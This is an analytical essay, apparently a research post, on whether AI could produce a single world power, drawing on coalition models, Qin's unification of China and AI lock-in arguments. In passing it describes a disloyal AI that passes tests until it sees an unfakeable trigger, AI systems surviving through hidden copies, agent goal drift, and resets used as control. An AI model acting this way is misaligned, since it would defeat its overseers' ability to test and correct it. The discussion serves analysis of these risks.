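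Having modest ambitions does not protect a power much either. A society that defends its land but never expands loses some of it whenever it is unlucky and never takes it back, so its expansionist neighbours eventually take it all. An AI power that wanted only to keep what it had would face the same problem.

### Buying safety with a transfer

In *The Balance of Power* (1989), the political scientists Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose described a way for a threatened state to survive without an ally's promise. In their model, any coalition with more than half of the world's resources can take everything from the others. A threatened state can give resources to another state until the recipient holds exactly half.

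Suppose three states have 45, 30 and 25 units of resources, and the two strongest threaten the weakest. The weakest gives 5 units to the strongest, which leaves the three with 50, 30 and 20. The strongest could hardly have done better by joining the attack. Its ally would have refused any division that gave the strongest more than 50, because the strongest could then have taken the ally's resources too.

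The new division is also safe from further attacks. The two smaller states together have only 50, which isn't enough to defeat the largest. The largest could join one of them against the other, but it would have to let its partner keep all the gains, so it has no reason to. The arrangement doesn't depend on promises, because the transfer happens immediately and removes the temptation to attack.

A very weak state can't save itself this way. If four states have 40, 30, 25 and 5, the smallest could give the largest everything it had and raise it only to 45. Nor does any coalition need its 5 to get past half. The others can absorb it without upsetting the balance, so in the model only states whose support could decide a contest are safe.

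This solution's main weakness is that it depends on strengths staying exactly where the transfer leaves them. If the largest state's resources grew from 50 to 51 while the others' stayed the same, it could take everything. In a real war, though, a power with 50.5 per cent of the total wouldn't be certain of an easy victory, and a rival with exactly half wouldn't be completely safe.

AI would make the calculation harder. A power that gives away chips loses their use, but it can give away a copy of its software and keep the original. The recipient gets stronger without the giver getting weaker, so the total also rises. Two powers would also have to agree on how much military strength the same software adds to each.

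### Groups that stop shrinking

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked why members of a ruling group who can purge their colleagues sometimes stop. In their model, any faction with more than half of the current group's power can permanently expel the rest. The survivors divide the benefits in proportion to their power, so each gets more in a smaller group. But no member can make a binding promise not to expel others later, so before joining a purge, each must consider whether they would be expelled next.

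If two members remain and one is even slightly stronger, the stronger expels the weaker. Suppose there are three, and none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of those two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, and all three remain.

In a group of four, however, three members can safely expel the fourth, because they know that the remaining group of three will be stable. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. A group of seven is stable if its members are nearly equal. Expelling anyone would take at least four of them, but the remaining group of four, five or six would then shrink to three. Those who would be expelled next would therefore refuse to join the first expulsion, and the other three would not have a majority.

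Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. The number of nearly equal powers at the start therefore determines how many remain:

| Powers at the start | Powers that remain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 14 | 7 |
| 15 to 30 | 15 |
| 31 to 62 | 31 |
| 63 to 126 | 63 |

The model also predicts which power is expelled. Suppose four powers have strengths of 28, 26, 24 and 22. Any three of them would be stable, but each member wants the weakest possible partners because they leave it a larger share. The three weaker powers therefore expel the strongest, and their shares become 36, 33 and 31 per cent.

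Here, how the spoils are divided doesn't affect anyone's strength, but in a contest over data centres or territory it would. If the power with 26 captured 25 of the expelled power's 28, it would have 51 of the total 100 and could expel both its partners. The three would therefore have to agree on who got what before they attacked, then make sure that none of them seized more than its share.

How equal the powers must be for a balance to last depends on how many there are. Three powers are stable as long as the strongest is weaker than the other two combined, which is always true if it is less than twice as strong as the weakest. For a group of 63, the same guarantee requires the strongest to be within about 3 per cent of the weakest. If strengths vary more than that, the group may settle at a different size. The result for three is much more useful than the result for 63 for thinking about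 great powers.

### Would 51 people outgrow the other 49?

Davidson's Forethought essay on economic growth raises a similar problem. Suppose 100 people each control the same share of the world's output. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of those 51 could outgrow the other 25 in the same way, and the leading group could keep shrinking, to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. People who foresaw this might prefer that no faction outgrew the others.

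Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's reasoning suggests that they could stop much sooner. If the shares were very slightly unequal, a group of 51 would later shrink to 31. The 20 who would then be excluded would refuse to join, so the group of 51 would never form. But 63 could exclude the other 37, knowing that they would exclude no one else later.

Davidson's shares are exactly equal, which changes the answer to 64. Two exactly equal members can't expel each other, so a pair is stable, and the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The difference hardly matters with 100 people, but it does with three powers, which would all survive if they were slightly unequal but would shrink to two if they were exactly equal.

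Davidson's faction also needs time to outgrow its rivals, while a majority in the coalition model can expel its rivals at once. With the growth equation and constant used earlier, a group that started with 51 per cent of output would have only 52 per cent after ten years. Meanwhile, if two of its members changed sides, the other side would have the majority. A group of 63 members would have 74 per cent after ten years, and it would take 14 defections at the start to give the other side a majority. The larger group would therefore be safer even if nobody worried about a later split.

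Davidson gives several reasons why a bloc of countries might go ahead despite the danger of splitting later. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller faction could use to exclude the rest. They might use AI to commit themselves never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half its economy from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power especially compelling.

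His point about commitment shows that in any balance of three, each power is safe only because the other two don't trust each other. If those two could prove they would never turn on each other, they could expel the third without fear.

### The assumptions compared

| | How far ahead do the powers look? | How does strength change? | Can a defeated power return? | Who survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
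| Wiseman | Very far | At random | No, though newcomers may enter | At most one, if his condition holds and nobody can enter |
| Levine and Modica | They do not plan | Through conquest and luck | Yes | Usually one, unless outsiders are strong |
| Niou, Ordeshook and Rose | To their rivals' responses | Through conquest and transfers | No | Every state that could tip the balance |
| Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin | To every later expulsion | It stays fixed | No | 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, if nearly equal |

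Krainin and Wiseman's model, like Wiseman's, assumes that the powers are patient and that their strength changes at random. In the models where several powers survive, strength is fixed or the powers adjust it deliberately. If luck could make any of three powers dominant, each would have to decide whether to attack before another got the chance. Neither a transfer nor the fear of being next would be enough to reassure it.

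None of these models includes unbreakable promises, and adding them could either keep the peace or destroy it. Wiseman notes that a price war need not happen if firms can commit to future prices, because a weak firm can then credibly promise a strong one a high share forever. In the model of repeated expulsions, the same ability would let a bare majority expel everyone else. The effect would depend on which powers could make such promises to each other. AIs built by the same developer might be able to prove their intentions to one another but not to outsiders, which would help them form such a majority.

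### Which assumptions fit AI powers?

Patience would vary with the kind of actor. An AI with open-ended goals might care about the far future almost as much as the present, whereas a government might care most about the next election. Patience makes treaties enforced by retaliation more stable, but in Wiseman's model it can make them less stable when one side can eliminate the other. An impatient government might therefore keep a peace that a patient AI would abandon.

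Without limits on growth, the powers' relative strength would probably change too fast for a transfer or a balance of three to last. A single breakthrough could make the largest power stronger than the others combined, as in a union with one fast-growing member, and the others could then no longer restrain it.

The assumption that elimination is permanent is the hardest to judge. An AI whose hardware was all in a few known data centres might be easy to eliminate, but one with hidden copies could return after its known hardware was destroyed. A nuclear state that had fallen behind in AI could still resemble Levine and Modica's outsiders, since it would be hard to invade and could do great damage to a would-be hegemon. This protection would last only until the leading AI power found a way to neutralise its weapons.

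Wiseman's version without new entrants therefore seems to fit best if the powers are AI systems that plan far ahead, can find all of one another's hardware, and cannot make binding promises. A lasting balance is more plausible among states with secure nuclear forces, because none of them could safely eliminate the others.

Controls on AI chips might make this balance less stable. They would help existing powers keep out newcomers, including dangerous ones. But if no newcomer could appear, a power that eliminated its partners would no longer need to worry about facing the next challenger alone.

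## Has history moved towards a single power?

History gives some evidence about which models of rivalry are more realistic, though the evidence is mixed. States have often come to dominate their regions, but no state has ever dominated the world, and there are far more independent states now than in 1945.

### How often did balances fail?

Balance-of-power theory, as made famous by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, predicts that states will arm themselves or form alliances against any state that threatens to dominate them all. Most of the evidence for it came from Europe after 1500. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Little and colleagues tested it elsewhere, in eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years.

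The team also published its cases as a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The cases include the Middle East during Assyria's expansion, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, Rome (two cases), China before 221 BC, the Americas, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The team classes a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. They count an action as balancing only if it aims to stop the potential dominant power, so a small kingdom that joined Assyria against a local enemy was doing the opposite.

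Judged by these rules, balancing failed repeatedly. Kaufman and colleagues report that their cases led "over and over again" to hegemony, meaning one state controlled the foreign policy of others.

States may fail to stop an aggressor partly because all of them benefit when it is stopped, but only those that act bear the burden. Suppose stopping one takes 30 units of resources and saves each of five states 10 units. Together they would gain 20, but no state would spend 30 alone to save 10, and each would prefer that the other four do it. It may also be unclear which state to stop, since states that join forces against an old hegemon can help a new one take its place.

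Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed this book and three others and concluded that international politics does not naturally tend towards balance. He explained in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that a weaker theory might survive if it separated what states do from what results. States might often try to balance power without reliably preventing domination.

Dominating most of a system falls far short of being a singleton, though. Rome counts as dominant even though the Parthian Empire lay to its east and unconquered German tribes to its north. The cases may also overstate how common hegemony was, because empires tend to leave better records than the small states they failed to absorb.

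### How Qin eliminated its rivals

Ancient China went further towards a single power than most of the other cases, because one state conquered every rival in the system. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with the European states of 1495 to 1815. For about three centuries, the Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would expect. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried to dominate the others and failed because of hostile alliances, overexpansion or internal quarrels.

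Qin was a relatively weak western state that mostly defended itself until it began reforms in 356 BC. It gave land to all registered men, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them. Appointed officials replaced the nobility and governed down to the village level. Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of the 51.

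Other states formed alliances against Qin only eight times in this second period. Three of the alliances defeated it, so joint resistance could work. But the six other leading states also fought one another for land in 27 of the 95 wars. Until an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC, it wasn't obvious that Qin was the greatest danger.

Qin also worked hard to keep its rivals divided. In 312 BC it promised Chu 600 *li* of territory for abandoning an alliance with Qi, then handed over only 6. In 247 BC an alliance under the sole command of a Wei general drove back Qin's army. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and his king dismissed him. Qin's rivals never formed another effective alliance.

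By then Qin held about half the territory in the system. It had taken land a piece at a time, using each gain as a base for the next campaign, and had killed large numbers of captured soldiers so that its enemies could not recover. It conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BC.

A long record of successful balancing is weak evidence that balancing will continue. An observer in China in 357 BC could have pointed to 300 years of failed bids for domination, but Qin was about to begin one that succeeded.

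### Why did nobody do the same in Europe?

Hui argues that European rulers raised armies in ways that weakened their own states. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, lenders took control of future taxes, and officials who had bought their posts kept part of the revenue. As a result, neither side could afford to defeat the other completely.

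Revolutionary France abandoned these methods for conscription and national taxation, and Hui thinks that by 1810 Napoleon was close to putting Europe on the path to unification that China had taken. But his sudden success alarmed everyone, whereas Qin seemed less threatening for decades because it had improved on methods its neighbours already used.

In a later discussion of her book, Hui explains that rulers' choices depended partly on whether trade expanded before or after the states became rivals. European kings could turn to bankers and military contractors, while early Chinese rulers had to build up their own administrations. On this account, neither outcome was inevitable. According to Hui's review of Dingxin Zhao's *The Confucian Legalist State*, Zhao disagrees and thinks the two regions developed in consistent directions, Europe towards constitutional government and industrial capitalism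 and China towards a bureaucratic empire.

The historian Walter Scheidel puts more weight on geography in *Escape from Rome* (2019). Northern China has a great plain from which one state could dominate the rest. It also borders the steppe, and the threat from mounted nomads encouraged large states to form. Mountains, peninsulas and seas divide Europe into several smaller centres, most of them far from the steppe. Rome ruled roughly four-fifths of Europeans at its height, and no later empire came near that share.

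Scheidel's best evidence is probably China's history after 221 BC. *Ancient China as an Empire* points out that China, which is roughly the size of Europe, reunified after every period of division. Bribes and broken promises might explain one unification, but hardly all of them. Hui's partial answer is that Qin's administrative system outlived the dynasty. After Qin collapsed in 206 BC, the Han used that system to restore the empire.

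Geography is a poor general explanation for whether rival states unite under one power. Kaufman and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect in their cases. Mountains may have kept the Greek cities apart, but they did not stop the Medes from uniting Iran, and the Sumerian cities stayed independent for a long time on flat land. The sea hindered Persia's invasion of Greece, but Rome used the Mediterranean as a transport route. Rome also united much of Europe despite its terrain, which Scheidel attributes to unusual conditions that never recurred.

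The two explanations are compatible. Terrain could affect how easy a region is to unite, while reforms and mistakes determine whether anyone unites it in a given century. With only two regions to compare, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### From 600,000 communities to 200 states

Over a longer period, the trend towards fewer and larger units looks much stronger. According to *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro (1970), people lived in independent bands and villages until about 5000 BC. Villages then began to combine, at an increasing pace, and the first state appeared around 4000 BC. Carneiro thought the main cause was war in places where the losers had nowhere to go. A defeated village in the Amazon could move deeper into the forest, but one in a Peruvian valley surrounded by desert had to submit.

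*Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (2009) proposes that conflict between groups favoured larger and more hierarchical societies, and tests the idea against a database of the largest territorial states.

In 1978 Carneiro estimated that there had been about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC. There are now about 200. He projected the decline forward and expected a single world state by about 2300. Raoul Naroll, another anthropologist, had earlier estimated a date of around 2200 from the growth of successive empires.

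These dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A fall from 600,000 to 200 in about 3,000 years means the number halved roughly every 260 years. If it kept halving at that rate, it would reach one around the year 4000. Carneiro's date is 1,700 years earlier because he assumed the decline would keep accelerating.

The count for 1000 BC is also a rough guess, since there are no records of how many villages existed. Most of the decline came from states and chiefdoms absorbing small communities that couldn't defend themselves, which is weak evidence about whether two nuclear powers would unite. Going from two powers to one would mean eliminating or absorbing the strongest remaining rival, with no third party left to fear, even though it appears on the curve as just another halving.

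The number of states has risen since 1945, when the United Nations had 51 members. It now has 193. A few of the new members were old countries that joined late, such as Switzerland in 2002, but most were former colonies or parts of states that had broken up. The Soviet Union alone became 15 states. If membership grew by the same proportion over the next 80 years, it would pass 700, but that projection is no more believable than Carneiro's date.

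The number of states has grown since 1900, but most of the new states could not resist a determined great power, so they do not add to the number of powers. That number has fallen. There were about eight great powers around 1900, and most lists today would have two or three.

Scholars disagree even about how many leading powers there are today. In 2023, Brooks and Wohlforth argued that the United States was still so far ahead that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar. *The End of the American Era* replied that Brooks and Wohlforth's own indicators suggested otherwise. Either way, the world is not a singleton, because China and Russia can refuse American orders.

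### Has conquest come back?

Much of the growth in the number of states has lasted because conquerors stopped eliminating them. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that had existed since 1816. Sixty-six had died, 50 of them violently, and nearly all the violent deaths came before 1945. Later exceptions include South Vietnam in 1975 and, briefly, Kuwait after Iraq annexed it in 1990.

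Fazal found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. She attributes the decline in state deaths after 1945 largely to an international norm against conquest, which the United States supported. Nuclear weapons and doubts about whether occupation was still profitable may also have contributed, and these causes are hard to separate because they became important at about the same time. If American support was essential, the norm could weaken quickly without it.

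States never stopped seizing smaller pieces of territory. Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state took territory outright, compared with 13 in which a state gave up territory after a public threat. In a 2020 article, he found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare since 1945, but attempts to take parts of them were much more common than earlier studies had suggested. Attackers increasingly chose thinly populated places without a garrison, hoping the owner would not go to war over them. Altman concluded that states were more restrained about starting wars than about taking land.

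Small seizures of territory leave the number of states unchanged, but they can add up. By the time Qin began its final conquests, two of its rivals had shrunk to the size of single prefectures. A nuclear power might also give up land piece by piece rather than risk annihilation over any one small loss.

Russia's war in Ukraine began in this way, with the almost bloodless seizure of Crimea in 2014. The full invasion of 2022 was closer to the older kind of conquest, since Russian troops tried to take the capital. They failed within weeks, but by the end of 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of the country. In October 2022, the UN General Assembly voted by 143 to 5 to condemn Russia's annexation of four more regions, but this did not reverse the annexation. Fazal warned that year that letting Russia keep its gains could make conquest more common again. The war is evidence that a large state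 will still attempt conquest, but it is not yet a case of state death, because Ukraine has survived.

### What kept empires from growing further

Distance was the most general obstacle, because an army gets weaker as it moves away from its base. Suppose an army has a strength of 100 at home and loses 5 per cent of what remains with every 100 kilometres. After 1,000 kilometres it has about 60, so a local rival with a strength of 60 can hold it off. If better roads halved the loss, it could go about 2,000 kilometres before its strength fell to 60. Qin dealt with the problem by advancing in stages.

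An empire also has to govern what it conquers. Qin could turn defeated states into prefectures because it could take over their existing officials and tax registers. Many European conquerors couldn't raise enough revenue from new territory to pay for conquering it. Strong local loyalties made rebellion more likely, and heavy demands could cause it even where those loyalties were weak. After unification, the First Emperor kept expanding the empire and demanded so much tax, labour and military service that revolts spread across it soon after his death.

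Expansion also brought empires into contact with new enemies. Kaufman and colleagues note that pressure from an empire gave tribes on its border reason to form states. Russia and later the United States came in from the edges of the European system and helped defeat attempts to dominate it. A power that ruled the whole Earth would face no such outsiders, so the collapse of regional empires is an imperfect guide to how long it would last.

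The world has never been united under a single power. The British Empire, the largest in history, had about a quarter of the world's land and people around 1920. The only worldwide system of states is the present one, which took shape in the nineteenth century and is still divided, so there is only one case to study.

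## Would AI remove the forces that have broken up large powers?

Large powers of the past rarely lasted. Rivals invaded them, rulers died without good successors, and generals or subjects rebelled. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could remove most of these dangers, so that a single world power could last far longer than any empire has. This does not mean that such a power will form, and some of the same changes would also help rival powers last.

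### Foreign enemies

The first of the paper's four past sources of instability is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to other states after 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but it began to rearm when an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad.

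A world government would have no foreign enemies unless it met an alien civilisation, but that security would come from unification rather than from AI. While several powers remain, each still has foreign enemies, and AI may give those enemies better weapons. *AGI and Lock-in* does not argue that a world government will form. Both its case for stability and its AI-run treaty enforcer start with an institution that already dominates everyone else.

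### Ageing and succession

An AI doesn't have to age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Yet an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

These findings are compatible. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died but changed course, and many dictators lose power long before old age. Ageless rulers would therefore make a power's aims steadier but do little to prevent its overthrow. They could also keep a rivalry going indefinitely, so agelessness does not favour one power over several.

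### New technology

Inventions can favour some values over others. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that this effect will end once a civilisation has made every major invention. Even before then, a dominant power with unlimited loyal AI workers could probably keep any weak faction from overtaking it. AI systems with different goals might also be equally good at making money and weapons, in which case competition would no longer favour particular values.

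A small advantage in growth is enough to upset a balance between equal powers. Suppose five powers start at the same size, and one has values that let it grow at 4 per cent a year while the others grow at 3. Its share of the total rises from 20 to 40 per cent in a century, and to 63 per cent in two. But a faction that started with 1 per cent of the world's resources and had the same advantage would need about 475 years to catch up with a power that held the rest, which would give the dominant power plenty of time to copy the faction's methods or suppress it.

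### Rebellion

Soldiers and officials can turn against a government or stand aside while others overthrow it. If loyal AI systems replaced them, this kind of coup would be impossible, and rebels would have to defeat the government's whole force without inside help.

The government could also afford to watch everyone. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000, but two tenfold price cuts would bring that below $900.

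This would make rival powers, like a world government, harder to overthrow from within. The paper's main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a hack might do far more damage where one system runs everything. AI soldiers that share a flaw might all mutiny at once, which human soldiers seldom do.

### Could an AI keep the same goals?

Even if rulers no longer die and soldiers no longer mutiny, the AI systems might still change. Preserving a record of their goals is fairly easy. If a computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting a piece of data, the majority of three independent copies will be wrong only about 3 times in a million. Repeating each step of a calculation on separate hardware protects against errors in the same way.

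Error correction makes a program run as written, but the program can still learn something that changes its goals. This is a serious possibility if its values are not separate from the rest of its workings. Concepts can also shift, so an AI instructed to give every citizen one vote would have to decide what that meant once people could copy themselves.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes giving less power to systems that have been learning for a long time, and resetting systems often. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of developing different goals. After ten years, about 31 per cent of such AIs would have different goals. If their operators restored each one to its original state every 30 days, no more than about 0.3 per cent would have different goals at any given time.

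Some jobs take longer than 30 days to learn. The operators could train a copy, test it thoroughly and return to that version at each later reset, while less experienced copies checked its decisions. But some situations are easy to recognise and almost impossible to fake in a test. A disloyal AI could behave well until it saw, for example, the factors of a number too large for its testers to factorise. Supervisors would have to watch it closely whenever such a situation arose, or learn to read its intentions directly.

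The paper acknowledges that some sources of goal drift cannot be ruled out, and its most confident claims are about a civilisation willing to stop changing altogether. Only a power without rivals could safely do that, because one that has to keep up with others must keep learning, which gives its goals more chances to change.

### How large can an organisation grow?

The cost of coordinating people also limits how large organisations can grow. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) points out that this cost rises faster than the number of people, so companies eventually stop growing even though many industries reward size.

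Suppose a company has fixed costs of 10,000, each worker produces 100, and coordinating each pair of workers costs 0.01. Profit per worker is highest with about 1,400 workers. Beyond that, the extra coordination costs more than the company saves by spreading its fixed costs over more workers.

Dai thinks a company whose workers were all AIs loyal to the chief executive would avoid almost all the coordination costs that arise because people want different things. These include the agency costs that he had earlier counted against company mergers. The AIs would not need explicit utility functions, so this could work even for systems that could not merge their goals. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not run an entire economy. A country that put all its productive resources under one AI might outcompete countries that refused to.

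It matters whether AI removes all the coordination costs or only most of them. In the example, cutting them by 99 per cent raises the best size for a company tenfold, to about 14,000 workers, but it would still be one company among many. Scale also does not determine which country wins, because rivals with equally good AI could centralise in the same way and remain separate powers.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already imagined organisations made of copied workers. The workers are emulations, software that reproduces how particular human brains work. A *superorganism* is a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. It could save a worker's state when she is most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also try different kinds of training on millions of copies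 and keep only the best.

Copies of one trusted mind could staff a whole army, police force and civil service, with frequent resets to keep them loyal. A superorganism made up of such copies might also be hard to deter, as an AI with backups might be, because it could replace the members it lost to retaliation.

Shulman also describes how superorganisms might unite. Two of them could form joint inspection teams with copies from each side, then return the inspectors to saved states to erase what they had seen. He thinks superorganisms would have a strong motive to extend such arrangements worldwide, because unrestrained competition would push them all into risky changes to their own minds. His argument that a single power might form depends on rivals trusting the inspections.

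### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are common at small scales but not large ones. The parts of one brain work together more closely than the members of a species, and a team usually shares more values than a nation does. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

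He also thought that relying on one standard mind would slow innovation. If one copy learned surgery and another learned mining, there might be no easy way to combine what they had learned. The copy that was best on average could be worse at every job than a specialist. People already coordinate through property, contracts and trade without sharing values, so he expected organisations of copies to be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but not worldwide.

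The company example supports this conclusion as long as some coordination costs remain. The point about combining specialists may be weaker for AI systems designed to share what they learn than for emulated brains. Contracts can replace shared values within a country, where courts can enforce them. Rival powers have no court above them, so they would gain more from shared values than companies do.

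### Do copies grow apart?

Hanson's prediction that separate copies will diverge has some experimental support. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents that started with identical prompts developed different strategies for reproducing in a simulated world, some cautious and some risky. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), agents in and around a simulated bar split into groups, and a few stayed outside until the end. Their messages became more alike as they talked, but their memories kept them distinct. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) describes another study in which agents formed opinions that could override the identities they started with.

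In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with lasting memories on the open internet for about twelve weeks and reported that the agents became distinct individuals. They call the work a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. The agents did not all use the same underlying model, so they may have differed from the start.

Most of these are differences in habits and roles, which need not threaten a common cause. A surgeon and a soldier behave differently but can be loyal to the same state. Studies that look more directly at values find less change. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated characters particular values and followed them through repeated conversations. With the steadiest model, GPT-4o, 1.9 per cent drifted by a strict measure. But these characters only talked, and had no power to gain by changing sides.

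*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested agents whose instructions conflicted with values such as security and privacy. Two of the three models readily broke the instructions but resisted giving up the values. The third, Grok Code Fast 1, did not show this tendency. Training may therefore hold a group of copies together better than orders do. The same training might also let an enemy get every copy to disobey at once by faking a security problem.

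Agents are harder to reset when they keep memories. Biased memories made every model in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) use its tools worse. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it build up memories, then restored the original description. On one model, the agent's answers were then further from its original answers than they had been after the edit alone. Clearing the memories as well would restore the model's original input exactly, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

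Copies that continue training separately may also find one another's reasoning harder to follow. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained five versions of each of three small models on the same maths problems, either by teaching them to imitate worked solutions or by rewarding only correct final answers. They then tested how well each version could guess another's answer from part of its written reasoning. Llama and Gemma versions trained by reward were worse at guessing one another's answers than those trained by imitation. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed the opposite.

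Sullivan and Koller measured language rather than values, and their models were tiny by current standards. Still, the proposal to have copies supervise one another works much less well if they cannot follow each other's reasoning, because even copies that kept the same goals could be unable to confirm it.

Some divergence among a power's copies may be predictable. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes repeated runs of one simulated world from the same starting point, in which certain pairs of agents formed lasting partnerships more often than chance would explain. A power might run similar trials to learn which jobs change its copies most.

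Whether drift broke a power apart would depend on how many copies changed and whether they changed in the same way. If a few copies changed in different directions, the majority could restore them. If the same argument persuaded all of them, the power would stay united but pursue a different goal. If half changed one way and half another, the power could face a civil war between equal sides. Experiments lasting weeks cannot show how likely each outcome would be over centuries.

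### Delays in control

Slow communication made past empires hard to govern, but it would be a minor problem for an AI power on Earth. A signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the planet through optical fibre. Even to an AI that thought 1,000 times faster than a person, this delay would seem like less than two minutes.

In space, though, a distant colony would have to make its own decisions because messages would take so long. A question to Mars and its answer can take 44 minutes, which would seem like a month to an AI that thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a human. An exchange with the nearest star takes more than eight years, or over 8,000 years of that AI's thinking time.

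*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a civilisation could either limit itself to a few nearby solar systems or send out copies with fixed values and an agreed procedure for resolving differences. Staying nearby would give up most of the universe. Sending out copies might preserve the original values across a galaxy. But nobody could quickly overrule a colony that departed from them, so the colonies would be more like a community with common beliefs than a state with one government.

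### Would a single power form in the first place?

A power that could last for millions of years would still have to overcome its rivals first, which is difficult with a small lead. If training each new generation of AI takes three to six months, a leader six months ahead completes only one or two generations before its rivals reach the level it started from. To gain a decisive advantage, it would have to double its abilities in much less than six months.

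How long a leader keeps its advantage also depends on the returns to self-improvement. Suppose the leader is one year ahead and both sides follow the same path. If ability doubles every year, the leader always has twice its rival's ability. If returns diminish so that ability grows with the square of time, the leader has four times its rival's ability in its second year but only 1.23 times in its tenth. With increasing returns, its relative advantage would grow.

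Today's models need exponentially more resources for each reduction in error, which suggests diminishing returns. New chips and power stations also take months or years to build. But an AI might improve the software around it, or learn new skills, without waiting for another training run. And a leader whose advantage was shrinking could still win if it disabled its rivals before they caught up.

Rivals can also ally against the strongest power, as human players often do in multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization. Although growth compounds in these games, many settle into two nearly equal alliances. But players can communicate instantly and usually care only about winning, while real powers may hesitate or fight each other, as Qin's rivals did. Even if real powers followed the same pattern, two permanent blocs would be far fewer powers than most games start with.

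*AGI and Lock-in* gives a more general reason to expect a permanent order eventually. If the world has the same small chance each year of entering a state that nothing can end, it will almost certainly enter one at some point. With a chance of 0.1 per cent a year, the probability is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and above 99.9 per cent after 10,000.

But a permanent order could contain many powers. The paper itself gives the example of independent groups that settle space in different directions and can never again coordinate. If this were three times as likely to happen each year as the rise of a permanent single power, the world would have a three in four chance of ending up divided.

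Distant settlements might be easy to defend once well established, so a power could try to stop its rivals from leaving Earth. It could then claim most of the universe without conquering them. It would have to keep them on Earth until its own settlements were too strong to dislodge, which could take thousands or even millions of years.
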